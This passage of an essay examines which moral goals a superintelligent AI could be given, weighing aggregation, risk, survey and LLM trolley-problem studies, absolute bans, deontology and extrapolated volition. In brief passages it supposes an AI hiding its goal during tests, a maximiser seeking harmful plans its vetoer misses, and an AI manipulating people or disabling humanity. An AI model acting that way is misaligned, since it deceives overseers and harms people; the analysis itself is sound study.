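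Hart replies that arm length is irrelevant. He thinks we should decide separately when neither choice restricts the other, which is true in both cases here. This removes the absurdity about arms, but by deciding separately you let one man die and 100 people become paraplegic, although you were free to save all of them. If you had been offered the same two outcomes as a package, then under Hart's rule you should have chosen the other one.

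### Judging risks before and after the event

Opponents of full aggregation also disagree about how to treat risk. Some judge a policy by the risk that each person faces before the event, and others by the harms that people end up suffering, whoever they turn out to be.

*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross 1998) presents an argument that depends on this difference. The first premise is that one person dying is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death. The second is that five million people running that risk is better than each of them having a headache for a day. The conclusion is that one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

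Opponents of aggregation can resist this argument, but each way of doing so has a difficulty. If five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, five of them die on average. Opponents who judge the risk after the event can deny that it is better than five million headaches, because about five deaths are worse than any number of headaches. But most of us would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to escape a day's headache. Opponents who judge the risk before the event can accept that it is better than the headaches, but deny that one person's certain death is better than the risk, because that person has a far stronger claim than anyone who faces a tiny risk. But then they prefer about five deaths to one.

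The two methods diverge completely in a larger case. An agent makes a billion decisions, each about a different person. In each, it can either spare the person a migraine or remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death. This risk is smaller than the risk of driving a mile to a chemist, so everyone would rather be spared the migraine. If the agent always does what each person prefers, and the risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that exactly one person does, and a 26% chance that more do. If the risks are linked, as in a raffle with one fatal ticket, exactly one person dies.

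The agent's policy is better for everybody when judged before the event. Limited aggregation forbids the raffle when it is judged afterwards, because it sacrifices one life to prevent migraines, even though linking the risks doesn't change anyone's prospects. Judging each decision before the event also gives the wrong answer if the same person bears every risk. If that person were Ben, each decision alone would hardly endanger him, but he would have a 63% chance of dying overall so that a billion strangers could avoid migraines. The agent has to consider his risk from all the decisions together.

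In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar describes the conflict as one between three attractive judgements. The first is that saving a life matters more than preventing any number of headaches. The second is that, in a single choice, we should prevent enough headaches rather than a small enough risk of death. The third is that we may keep making such choices, even though we know that some of the risks will eventually lead to deaths.

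Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses this kind of case against limited aggregation. If each decision is right and together they let someone die to prevent migraines, it is hard to see how limited aggregation can forbid that result. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same problem arises without risk, and that the mistake is to assume that a series of permissible choices must itself be permissible. That assumption also fails in other cases. Someone who thinks neither law nor music the better career may give up a law job with a bonus for a place in an orchestra, and later give up that place for the same law job without the bonus. Each swap is reasonable, but together they lose the bonus. Wu's reply shows that Horton's argument is not conclusive, although an agent that expects to make a billion such decisions still needs to know when to stop making them.

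*A New Puzzle for Limited Aggregation* describes three ships on a circular route, carrying 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 passengers. They all break down at a random moment, and a rescuer can reach either the nearest ship or the next one, but going to the next one means a stressful delay for the people saved. Without rescue, the lone passenger will die, each of the 1,000 will suffer a severe impairment, and each of the million a mild one. Limited aggregation can favor the 1,000 over the one, the million over the 1,000, and the one over the million, so the farther ship can have the stronger claim whichever ship is nearest. But each ship is equally likely to be nearest, so always going to the nearest ship would give every passenger the same chance of rescue without the delay. Following limited aggregation can therefore leave every passenger with worse prospects, as judged before the breakdown, than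 always going to the nearest ship.

### Small effects on billions of people

When an AI makes decisions for everyone, small effects add up to enormous totals. If it saved each of eight billion people a minute a day, it would save about 15,000 years every day, equal to about 190 lives of eighty years. If it valued a minute of saved time as much as a minute of life and added up the minutes, it would accept 100 deaths a day for this convenience. Limited aggregation would forbid the exchange if the deaths were certain.

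Refusing to add up harms and benefits also affects how much we should do about AI. Moreno considers a philanthropist who can pay for malaria nets or for research on AI alignment. If we add up benefits, the research is much better, because it might affect vast numbers of future people. If we compare people one by one, a child who is likely to catch malaria next year has a much stronger claim than anyone whose chances the research improves slightly. Moreno concludes that if we compare people this way, we should concentrate on the near and medium term. According to a *Summary* of a working paper by Emma Curran, future people have only weak claims to efforts to prevent catastrophes, whether we judge before or after the event, even if their lives matter as much as ours.

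This is a serious problem, and it does not depend on future people. Suppose the same money could either save one child for certain or fund research that reduces the chance of an AI killing all eight billion of us by one in 100,000. The research would save 80,000 lives on average, but each person's risk would fall by only one in 100,000, so the child would have by far the strongest claim. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than certain harm to a few. That seems right here, because a theory that always required saving the child would give almost any certain death priority over almost any unlikely catastrophe.

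Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, limits aggregation differently, proposing to measure a system's value by how it affects people's lasting ability to flourish. Ruan denies that gains elsewhere can make up for losses below critical thresholds. Such a threshold would stop an AI from ruining a few people for the convenience of billions. But the designer would still have to decide how much risk of crossing it to allow, as with an infinite penalty for killing.

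## How people and current AI models judge such trade-offs

Philosophers test theories about rights and aggregation against their own reactions to imagined cases. Psychologists have put similar cases to thousands of people, and researchers now put them to language models too. Most of these experiments are about whether to kill one person to save several, so they are more relevant to the objection from rights than to attachment or the replacement of humanity.

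### The repairman, the robot and the engineers

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, report an experiment with 1,002 American adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a mine train with no brakes. If nobody acts, the train will hit a wall and kill the four miners on board. Switching it to a side rail will save them but kill a miner working there. Chen and Xie asked participants whether switching the train was permissible and whether it should be done.

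| Whose decision participants judged | Permissible | Should be done |
|---|---|---|
| A human repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly, and chance could easily explain the 5.6-point gap in the last column. Mentioning the engineers lowered the share who would permit the robot to act by about 9 points. If the mention made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur only about 3% of the time. In judgments of what should be done, the drop is clear only in comparison with the robot whose makers the story left out, since the difference from the repairman may be due to chance.

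Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. Programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing rule, which people may find worse than a single desperate act. Or people may object to giving a machine such decisions at all. The participants' written comments give some support to the second explanation for the programmed robot, since 12.4% of them mainly objected to a robot deciding who lives, compared with 7.6% when the story did not mention engineers. But only 5.6% made this objection when judging the engineers themselves, so it does not explain the drop there. (A language model sorted the comments, and Chen and Xie treat this part as exploratory.)

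If people object to the standing rule rather than the single choice, the result matters for superintelligence, because a value target is a standing rule for every future case. Someone could approve of the repairman's choice and still not want anyone to build a machine that always chooses this way.

About 9% of participants said that switching the train was impermissible but should be done. They may think that switching is wrong but still worth doing to save four people. A survey with only one of the two questions would have counted them simply as supporters or opponents.

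The mine train comes from a 2015 experiment by Malle and colleagues, who found that people expected robots to make the utilitarian choice more often than humans. This well-known finding has not held up well for this kind of case. According to Chen and Xie, Malle's group has since run thirteen studies and found that people hold humans and robots to similar standards. The lasting difference is that people blame a human less than a robot for doing nothing. But in a 2023 study by Chu and Liu, where the plan used the victim as a means, fewer participants thought a human should sacrifice the victim than thought a robot should.

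### Fairness and trust

Chen and Xie report that Kneer and Viehoff found in 2025 that, when scarce resources are shared out, people want an AI to choose fairness over the greatest total welfare more often than they want a human to. So we can't conclude that people want machines to be utilitarian in general. They may accept a robot that switches the train but reject one that gives every dose of a drug to the patients who would gain most.

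*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compares two rules for dividing money between groups that want different things. One adds up the groups' utilities, and the other, Nash welfare, multiplies them. Participants strongly preferred the compromises with the highest product. This is evidence that people don't judge the fairness of a compromise by simply adding up utilities, though the stakes were much lower than life and death.

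Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four experiments on trust in moral advisers, with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read two dilemmas, each with advice from a different adviser. The advisers were human experts for half of the participants and AI systems for the other half. One adviser recommended killing one person for the greater good, and the other said that killing people is wrong even when it has good consequences.

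In some dilemmas the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a room with several patients into a room with one person. Here 70% of participants favoured the sacrifice and 18% opposed it. In others the death was the means of saving people, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the people hiding in a cellar. Here 42% favoured the sacrifice and 46% opposed it.

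Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, even when the advice was identical. They also trusted utilitarian advisers less when the death was a means to an end. This is partly because people trust advisers who agree with them. But once Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement, participants in both kinds of dilemma placed more trust in the advisers who rejected killing. Participants who agreed with an AI's advice were also less confident that they would agree next time than those who agreed with a human's.

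One explanation is that someone who would sacrifice you for a larger number of people is a risky friend. Another is that utilitarians are hard to predict. Myers and Everett cite an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which people judged utilitarians to be as moral as non-utilitarians once the utilitarians seemed predictable. If this second explanation is right, a utilitarian AI might win trust by publishing exactly how it decides, but the first explanation would still apply.

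Myers and Everett also distinguish two parts of utilitarian psychology. "Instrumental harm" is the willingness to hurt innocent people for a greater good, and "impartial beneficence" is giving everyone's interests equal weight, without favouring oneself or one's family. Philosophers who accept one usually accept the other, but among ordinary people the two are only weakly related. People who accept instrumental harm tend to score lower on empathic concern, while people who accept impartial beneficence tend to score higher.

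These two parts closely match the objections from rights and from attachment. A designer can therefore use a survey about trains to learn something about how people would react to an AI that takes Ben's marrow, but very little about how they would react to one that breaks its promise to Ana.

### A "utilitarian turn" in language models?

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-mini, a "reasoning" model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. They asked each model many times for a yes-or-no answer on whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem and whether to push the man off the footbridge. The reasoning model gave "decisively more utilitarian answers", and the researchers suggested that better logic might make models more utilitarian.

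In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test in March 2026 with four OpenAI models and varied the wording. The original prompt only names the dilemma and asks "Should I pull the lever?" Another version describes the whole scene, and a third asks whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of utilitarian answers in 100 attempts at each.

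| Model | Trolley: original | Trolley: described | Trolley: permissible? | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

The apparent turn on the trolley problem comes from the wording. GPT-4o chose the utilitarian answer only 14% of the time on the original prompt because it refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of attempts, probably because a request for personal advice about killing triggered its safety training. It chose the utilitarian answer almost every time with either of the other wordings. The footbridge results give Pfeffer and colleagues some support, since the two reasoning models often recommended pushing the man once the prompt described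 the scene. But o3's rate of favoring the push fell from 43% to 9% when the prompt asked whether it was permissible instead.

Some of these numbers do not measure moral judgement. GPT-4o-mini kept answering "yes" to the trolley problem even when Himmelreich reversed what "yes" and "no" meant. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which several models instead leaned towards "no" and towards doing nothing. Answers also changed over time. The same version of GPT-4o gave 30% utilitarian answers to the original trolley prompt on 5 March and 14% nine days later.

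In the described scenes, GPT-4o chose to pull the lever every time and never chose to push the man. A welfare maximiser would treat the two cases alike, because each action kills one person and saves five. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who believed in rights, drew the same distinction as GPT-4o in 1985, though in 2008 she gave up the view that a bystander may turn the trolley. A model can therefore score 100% on a "utilitarian" measure while giving the same answers as a philosopher who rejects utilitarianism.

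The reasons that models give are not a reliable guide either. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports that, across more than 600 trolley problems, models' reasoning before an answer leaned towards duties and rules, while their explanations afterwards leaned towards consequences. Instructions can also override a model's own leaning. When Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim told models to decide on deontological grounds, o3-mini did so faithfully, though GPT-4 "essentially" ignored the instruction and stayed utilitarian.

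Models may also answer differently in groups. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), copies of the same model discussed dilemmas for several rounds. The groups were more likely than single copies to endorse harming a minority to increase total welfare. Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, so testing models one at a time may miss this shift.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares AI models with people on a decision that hospitals face, which patient should receive a kidney. The models agreed with people about clear cases but diverged sharply on contested ones. When two patients had similar claims, people were often undecided, while the models usually picked one, even when they could choose to flip a coin. This suggests that the models lack the sense of fairness behind Diamond's coin toss, or at least do not act on it unprompted.

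The best evidence on attachment comes from *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025). Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. The gap was widest for disloyal behaviour, which the models rated as less wrong than people did. More capable models were generally further from the human ratings.

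This seems to be fairly weak support for critics who fear that AI will disregard special ties. One of the loyalty scenes shows an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year, which is much less serious than abandoning a friend. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may score low because it often conflicts with honesty, which companies train into their models. Someone can also care little about company loyalty and still be devoted to their children.

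All these results are about models from 2025 or earlier. Since even the same model's answers can change within nine days, these results are a poor basis for predicting how newer models will answer.

### Talking to a moral chatbot

Users may adopt the moral views a chatbot expresses. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up one version of GPT-4o to argue from deontological principles and another from utilitarian ones. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more.

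The measure, called process dissociation, separates two tendencies that a single trolley question mixes together. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten, a similar act does too little good to justify it, so both theories reject it. Let R₁ be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the theories disagree, and R₂ the share when they agree. The usual formulas for the utilitarian tendency U and the deontological tendency D are

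U = R₂ − R₁ and D = R₁ / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects 90% of the harmful acts when the theories agree and 50% when they disagree has a U of 0.4 and a D of about 0.83. This person dislikes harming people but also pays attention to results. Someone who approves of every harmful act scores 0 on both U and D, which reflects callousness, although a simple count of "utilitarian" answers would give this person a perfect score.

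Each chatbot strengthened its own tendency in the people who talked to it and left the other tendency about the same. After the discussions, people who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on the utilitarian measure than people who had talked to the other one, so a typical member of the first group scored higher than roughly 84% of the second. Two weeks later the gap was still 0.73. On the deontological measure, the second group scored higher, by 0.90 standard deviations at first and 0.53 two weeks later.

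These effects are large, but the conditions were favourable. Each participant had about 50 exchanges with a chatbot, all about moral dilemmas. The final test used the dilemmas they had already discussed, so some participants may have remembered conclusions rather than adopted a principle.

In a second experiment, 274 Americans, including a group that talked to no chatbot, also answered questions about eleven proposed policies, among them abortion rights, gun restrictions, the death penalty and compulsory organ donation. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological chatbot, by strengthening people's deontological tendency, made them less willing to vote for each of the eleven. Since these policies appeal to opposite political camps, the chatbot probably made people warier of change in general. The stronger utilitarian tendency had no clear effect on willingness to vote for any of the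 policies, perhaps because people who agree that results matter still disagree about what the results will be.

The chatbots never mentioned these policies. A company that chooses a moral theory for its chatbot may therefore change its users' politics without intending to.

### What verdicts cannot settle

Even if 95% of people thought the repairman should switch the train, that would not prove utilitarianism, since most people can be wrong. The trolley case is also a poor test of the theory because many rival theories give the same answer, and many people who would switch the train also believe in rights. The footbridge case is a weaker test than it seems, too. Himmelreich cites work by Kahane and colleagues suggesting that people who accept such sacrifices can be more self-centred than others, so someone may give the utilitarian answer out of indifference to others rather than concern for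 everyone.

Popular reactions still have some weight, because philosophers on both sides appeal to intuitions, and a reaction that thousands of people share is less likely to be a quirk. But a utilitarian can explain some of these reactions away, as Norcross does when he says that nobody can imagine ten billion headaches. Surveys don't show whether the people who answered had managed to imagine that many.

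The surveys are more useful to a designer as predictions of how people will respond to an AI. A utilitarian AI that people distrust will do less good than one they consult, so even a utilitarian has to take Myers and Everett's results into account.

A language model's verdicts are even weaker evidence of its goals. A model whose written answer recommends pulling a lever may do something quite different when it controls a real system. A superintelligence that maximised welfare might also hide its goal during tests. Reassuring answers from a very capable model are therefore weak evidence of its goals, though an alarming answer is still a reason to investigate a model.

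### Whether a rejected goal could be legitimate

Even if utilitarianism were true, it might be wrong to impose it. A superintelligence with a fixed goal could have more power over people than any government has had, and they could not vote it out or move away. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) separates the question of which principles an AI should follow from the question of who gets to choose them. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that AI systems should embody principles widely endorsed by the people they affect. By this standard, a company would wrong those people if it built universalist utilitarianism into a superintelligence without asking anyone, even if the theory were true.

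It is less certain that most people reject the goal. None of the experiments above tested whether people think a superintelligence should maximise total welfare, and someone could approve of one sacrifice without approving of a machine that would make every sacrifice of that kind. Participants would probably have rejected the goal by a wide margin if they had been told it might lead to their own replacement, but that is a guess.

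The demand for endorsement is also a problem for utilitarianism's rivals. About two thirds of Chen and Xie's participants would permit switching the train, so an AI that refused on principle would impose a minority's view. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (MINT Research), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that none of the leading alignment methods can justify morally controversial answers to people who reasonably disagree. These methods include crowdsourced judgements, training on human feedback and companies' written principles.

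Utilitarians can reply that majorities have often been wrong about whose interests matter. Bentham argued for the abolition of slavery and against cruelty to animals when the law allowed both. If the people with political power in his day had built a superintelligence around the principles they widely endorsed, it might still be protecting slavery. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, raise the more general worry that if evolution shaped our moral beliefs without regard to their truth, our current values may need drastic revision before we give them to an AI.

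The history of abolition supports utilitarians less than it seems to. Slavery persisted partly because the enslaved had no say, and a test that required asking everyone affected would have included them. Abolitionists also had to persuade people publicly, and legislatures could have repealed the laws they won. Someone who quietly gives a superintelligence a permanent goal doesn't have to persuade anyone and leaves no way to reverse the decision. If that goal led to our replacement, the people most affected would be those whose objections had been overruled.

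The reply is stronger when the victims are animals, future people or digital minds that do not exist yet, because they cannot endorse anything. Somebody has to represent them, and much of the disagreement between utilitarians and their critics is about how much weight those representatives should get. A permanent goal based on today's majority opinion could lock in our current treatment of animals. This counts against making any disputed goal permanent, whether it is popular or not.

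A utilitarian could accept a long delay while people argued about the goal. The case is harder if people have heard all the arguments and still say no. A utilitarian would then have to weigh their refusal against the gain and go ahead if the gain were large enough, whereas someone who believes in legitimacy would have to stop.

The utilitarian might also try to use the AI to change people's minds. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots changed people's moral views with a few exchanges about each dilemma, and a superintelligence could talk to everyone for years. If the AI then reported that most people endorsed its goal, their endorsement would not give it the authority it needed, because the AI itself would have caused them to agree.

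## Goals proposed instead of maximum welfare

Group prioritarianism and Eigenism change how an AI would add up welfare, while other proposals limit the adding up or replace it. Three cases from earlier sections help test these other proposals. In the first, an AI could use humanity's resources to support far happier minds. In the second, killing a healthy young man would save five patients. In the third, Ana is running into a burning building to save her son, and an AI that controls the doors could lock her son's door and open another, so that she saves two strangers instead.

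Leaving side effects aside, each goal would probably lead to these results:

| What the AI aims at | Happier minds could replace us | Killing one would save five | Ana's son or two strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most welfare | Replaces us | Kills him | Locks the son's door |
| The most welfare, without ever killing | Spares the living, but may discourage births | Refuses | Depends on whether locking the door counts as killing |
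| What people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer | Keeps us, unless reflection changes our minds | Probably refuses | Probably lets Ana choose |
| What is morally right | Depends on which moral theory is true | Depends on the theory | Depends on the theory |
| A bargain between moral theories | Shares the universe | Probably refuses | Probably lets Ana choose |
| The most welfare above a guaranteed minimum for each person | Spares the living, but may let humanity die out | Kills him | Locks the son's door |
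| Whatever certain people tell it to do | Depends on its orders | Depends on its orders | Depends on its orders |

### Absolute bans

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes forbidding an AI to do certain things, however much good they would do. A finite penalty would not be enough, because a large enough gain could outweigh it. The AI first compares its options by how well they respect its duties, and considers their value only to break ties. If it has a duty not to kill and no duty to save lives, it will not operate on the young man even to save a million patients.

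In the replacement case, a designer might instead try to teach the AI that humans are worth more than any number of super-beneficiaries. Barrington thinks this belief is false, and that the AI might find evidence against it and drop it. Making the AI too certain to change its mind could be worse, because it would draw further conclusions from the belief. It might conclude that human DNA makes us special, and replace us with creatures that have human DNA but no feelings. With a ban, the AI can believe that super-beneficiaries would be better than us and still leave us alive.

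How long humanity survives then depends on the rule's wording. "Never kill" would stop the AI from taking the food and energy we need, but not from persuading people to have fewer children until none were left. The wording also matters to Ana, because locking her son's door blocks a rescue already under way. Many people would call that killing him, but a designer would have to specify this in the rule.

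Barrington's best argument for bans works even if we don't believe in rights. Suppose there is one chance in a million that we would really want an AI to kill millions of people, and one chance in a thousand that a faulty AI would propose it. If an AI proposes it, the odds are about a thousand to one that the AI is faulty.

A utilitarian will reply that the ban makes a difference only when the AI expects killing to do more good, and that if the AI is right, people it could have saved will die. But a utilitarian designer also has to consider how often the AI would be right. Suppose it proposes killing a million people to save ten million, and that if it is wrong, the million die for nothing. Letting it go ahead saves lives on average only if it is more than 10% likely to be right. If the odds are a thousand to one against its being right, even a utilitarian should want the ban. This reason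 weakens as the AI builds up a record of good judgement, and at some point only people who believe in rights would still want to keep the ban.

### Bans and risk

An AI that refused to take any risk of killing could hardly do anything, as the ambulance example showed. Barrington therefore proposes that the AI work out the expected seriousness of the violation from each act, based on its probability and severity, and round the result. Suppose each killing counts as −1 and the AI rounds to the nearest 0.1. Sending the ambulance, with its one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian, comes to −0.000001, which rounds to zero. A 1% risk of killing one person also rounds to zero, but a 1% risk of killing a billion people comes to −10 million. If the AI instead ignored every risk of 1% or less, it would treat those two 1% risks alike.

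Many small risks can still add up to a killing. Barrington suggests that the AI could prevent this by rounding risks more finely once it has taken a certain number of them. That works for an agent that rarely endangers anyone, but an AI running thousands of hospitals might reach that number in a morning.

An infinite penalty gave no answer in the case of the AI that has poisoned five patients and could save them with the young man's organs, but rounding gives one. If the five deaths count as killings by the AI, Barrington's method scores operating as −1 and letting the five die as −5. The AI would therefore operate, which is the answer Thomson rejects.

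Barrington illustrates a stranger result of the method with a man called Ronnie, who is pointing a revolver at Amber. One of the revolver's 100 chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will let many other people die. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and not pulling it will do no harm.

Ronnie has a duty not to kill, but a 1% risk rounds to zero, so he should pull the trigger for the sake of the others. Yet if he knew which chamber was loaded, he should refuse, whichever it was. If it were the first, he would be certain to kill Amber, and if it were another, he would have no reason to frighten her.

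Barrington thinks this is reasonable for someone who cares about duties as well as results. But it gives Ronnie a reason not to check the gun. If he checks and finds the first chamber loaded, the others will die, but if he doesn't check, he may save them. A superintelligence with the same rule could have a reason to avoid learning whom its plans would kill. Its designers would also need to forbid it from deliberately avoiding that knowledge.

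Barrington suggests building such an AI from a maximiser, which looks for the most valuable plan, and a vetoer, which blocks any plan with too great a risk of breaking a duty. The maximiser would learn to avoid plans that the vetoer blocks. But it would also have a reason to look for harmful plans that the vetoer fails to recognise, and a more capable maximiser would find more of them.

### Duties that could end humanity

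A designer could replace utilitarianism with a full theory of duties instead of adding a ban to it. D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that several popular theories of this kind would be dangerous in a powerful machine.

Many deontologists, like Foot, hold that we have a stronger duty not to harm people than to help them. But creating a person causes harm, because every life contains some pain. If a typical life contains 90 units of pleasure and 10 of pain, and harms count ten times as much as benefits, the life scores 90 − 100 = −10. It is then wrong to have the child, even though the child would be glad to be alive.

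An AI that followed this theory would not create super-beneficiaries, operate on the young man or lock the door on Ana's son. Most critics of utilitarianism would agree with it in all three cases, but it could still cause human extinction.

Such an AI might do more than refuse to help anyone have children. Its duties cover only its own acts, but it may also have to consider what it will do later. If it expects people to use it to create 10²³ digital minds, it may see this as an enormous wrong that it is about to commit. Disabling ten billion humans first would then be the lesser wrong. Some deontologists accept that one may violate a few rights now to avoid violating more oneself in future.

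D'Alessandro also describes gentler methods that would not clearly break a rule against force. The AI could persuade a small number of leaders that having children is wrong, or buy up much of what civilisation needs and refuse to sell it at prices families can afford.

Other duty-based theories have similar problems. If we may not impose serious harm on people without their consent, then having children looks wrong again, because nobody can consent to being born. And theories like Taurek's, which do not add up deaths, do not treat extinction as especially bad. If an AI had to choose between letting everyone die and letting half of humanity die, and it held a lottery weighted by the number of people in danger, there would be a one in three chance that it let everyone die.

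The argument about birth depends on how heavily harms count. If they count only twice as much as benefits, the life in the example scores 90 − 20 = 70, and having the child is permissible. D'Alessandro worries that the theory resembles consequentialism more as the two weights get closer. The designer could keep the heavy weight and add a ban on discouraging births, but the AI's duty not to cause harm would conflict with that ban.

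If their moral theory implied that humanity should die out, most people would take that as evidence against it. D'Alessandro doubts that we could rely on an AI to do the same. This is a reason not to give any moral theory, including utilitarianism, to a machine that will act on whatever the theory implies. A utilitarian can add that the AI's caution about harm would deny good lives to everybody who would otherwise have had them.

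D'Alessandro also points out that four things have to go right before we can trust an AI's moral judgement. We have to choose the right theory and train the AI to follow it, and the AI has to apply it correctly and take accurate shortcuts when a full calculation would take too long. If each has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is about 66%, which is far too low for a decision that nobody can reverse.

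### What people would want

Another approach is to avoid choosing a moral theory. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004), a founder of AI safety research, objects to programming an AI with a short list of moral principles because the list may be wrong. He proposes that the AI work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. The AI would act where these wishes agree.

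In a simple example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so Fred really wants box B. In a harder example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred would be horrified at his plan once the hatred had faded, Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what Fred really wants.

When people's improved wishes conflict, a simple majority does not decide. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something also requires less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should then stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but should not fill our lives with them. If people's wishes are too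 chaotic to work out, the AI should shut down safely. (Yudkowsky soon had second thoughts about some of these rules, and suggested that a strong enough agreement should be able to rewrite the whole procedure.)

The proposal does fairly well in the three cases. Nearly everyone alive would object to being replaced, and objections carry extra weight. Most people also want surgeons to leave healthy patients alone and parents to be free to save their own children. The AI would have no goal of its own that conflicted with these wishes.

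But the AI follows what people would want after reflection, and reflection might make them utilitarians. Yudkowsky writes that if some moral argument is so self-evident that anyone with an open mind must accept it, the procedure will adopt its conclusion. He does not expect this, whereas Sidgwick believed he had found such an argument for universal benevolence. Similarly, KatjaGrace (2015) writes in *Superintelligence 24* that if people care about objective morality, an AI that follows their improved wishes will try to find out what it is.

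The way the AI combines people's wishes could also lead back to utilitarianism. Counting how many people want something and how strongly they want it is close to adding up preferences. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists ideas of Harsanyi and Railton among the proposal's closest predecessors, and both defended versions of consequentialism. Muehlhauser and Helm also recommend that designers use "ideal preference theories", which they group with theories that define welfare as the satisfaction of desires. An AI that simply added up everybody's improved preferences would be a preference utilitarian, and it might take the young man's organs because five people's combined wish to live is stronger than his.

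The outcome depends on what counts as an improvement. Learning where the diamond is improves Fred's judgement, but an AI might also find patterns of words or images that changed his mind without giving him a reason. Arbital's example is a rotating spiral that effectively hacks the brain. The AI should consider only changes of mind that Fred would endorse as the result of valid arguments, but he may have no clear view of which arguments are valid.

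Utilitarians object that the procedure consults only humans, so it counts the interests of animals and digital minds only as far as people would come to care about them. Yudkowsky expects moral growth, and suggests that we may one day see keeping chimpanzees in cages as we now see slavery. But if our improved selves did not come to see it that way, the procedure would not free the chimpanzees.

### What is morally right

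In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers telling the AI to do whatever is morally right and leaving it to work out what that is. The designers then wouldn't need to settle the philosophical disputes themselves. If there are no moral facts to find, the AI could shut down or follow some other instruction.

According to KatjaGrace's summary of the book, this goal is better than extrapolated volition if there are objective moral truths, but it could be terrible for us. An AI that discovered that hedonistic utilitarianism was true would turn us into hedonium. Designers who thought there was a 20% chance that it was true would therefore be accepting a 20% chance of extinction, even if their AI made no mistakes.

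Bostrom also considers a weaker instruction, under which the AI would choose whichever morally permissible option humanity's extrapolated volition prefers. On many ordinary moral views, this would leave us a lot of freedom, because giving away most of your money is good but keeping much of it is permissible. By the same reasoning, humanity might be allowed to keep its galaxy.

The AI loses this freedom if classical utilitarianism is true. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* quotes Bostrom as saying that an act is permissible on this view only if "no other action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering". Unless several options tie for best, the AI then has only one permissible act, and it does the same as if its designers had told it to do what is right. If the AI discovered instead that the scalar version of utilitarianism was true, "permissible" would have no clear meaning,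 and its designers would have had to tell it in advance what to do in that case.

Arbital's article proposes that the meaning of "right" depends on what we would want after reflection. If so, an AI that did what was right would follow something close to Yudkowsky's procedure, and would not be bound by a moral truth indifferent to human concerns. But many utilitarians would reject this definition because they believe that suffering would be bad whatever anyone wanted.

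People who dislike the outcome could also deny that morality always comes first. In an example D'Alessandro borrows from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, Andrea can attend a distant college she has long planned for or stay near home to support her struggling family. Dorsey thinks morality requires Andrea to stay, but that it would still be reasonable for her to go. Humanity might similarly have good reason to refuse extinction even if accepting it were morally best.

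A utilitarian would answer that Andrea's family loses only some support, while our refusal would prevent an astronomical number of happy lives. The difference is large, but humanity would also give up far more than Andrea would.

### A parliament of moral theories

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord have suggested handling moral uncertainty with an imaginary parliament. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the probability that it is true. The delegates bargain and vote on what to do, each trying to get the best result by the standards of its theory.

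Under majority voting, a theory with a probability of 51% would win every vote. Bostrom therefore suggested that the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, even though the parliament actually adopts the option with the most votes. This gives even a large group of delegates a reason to compromise rather than risk defeat.

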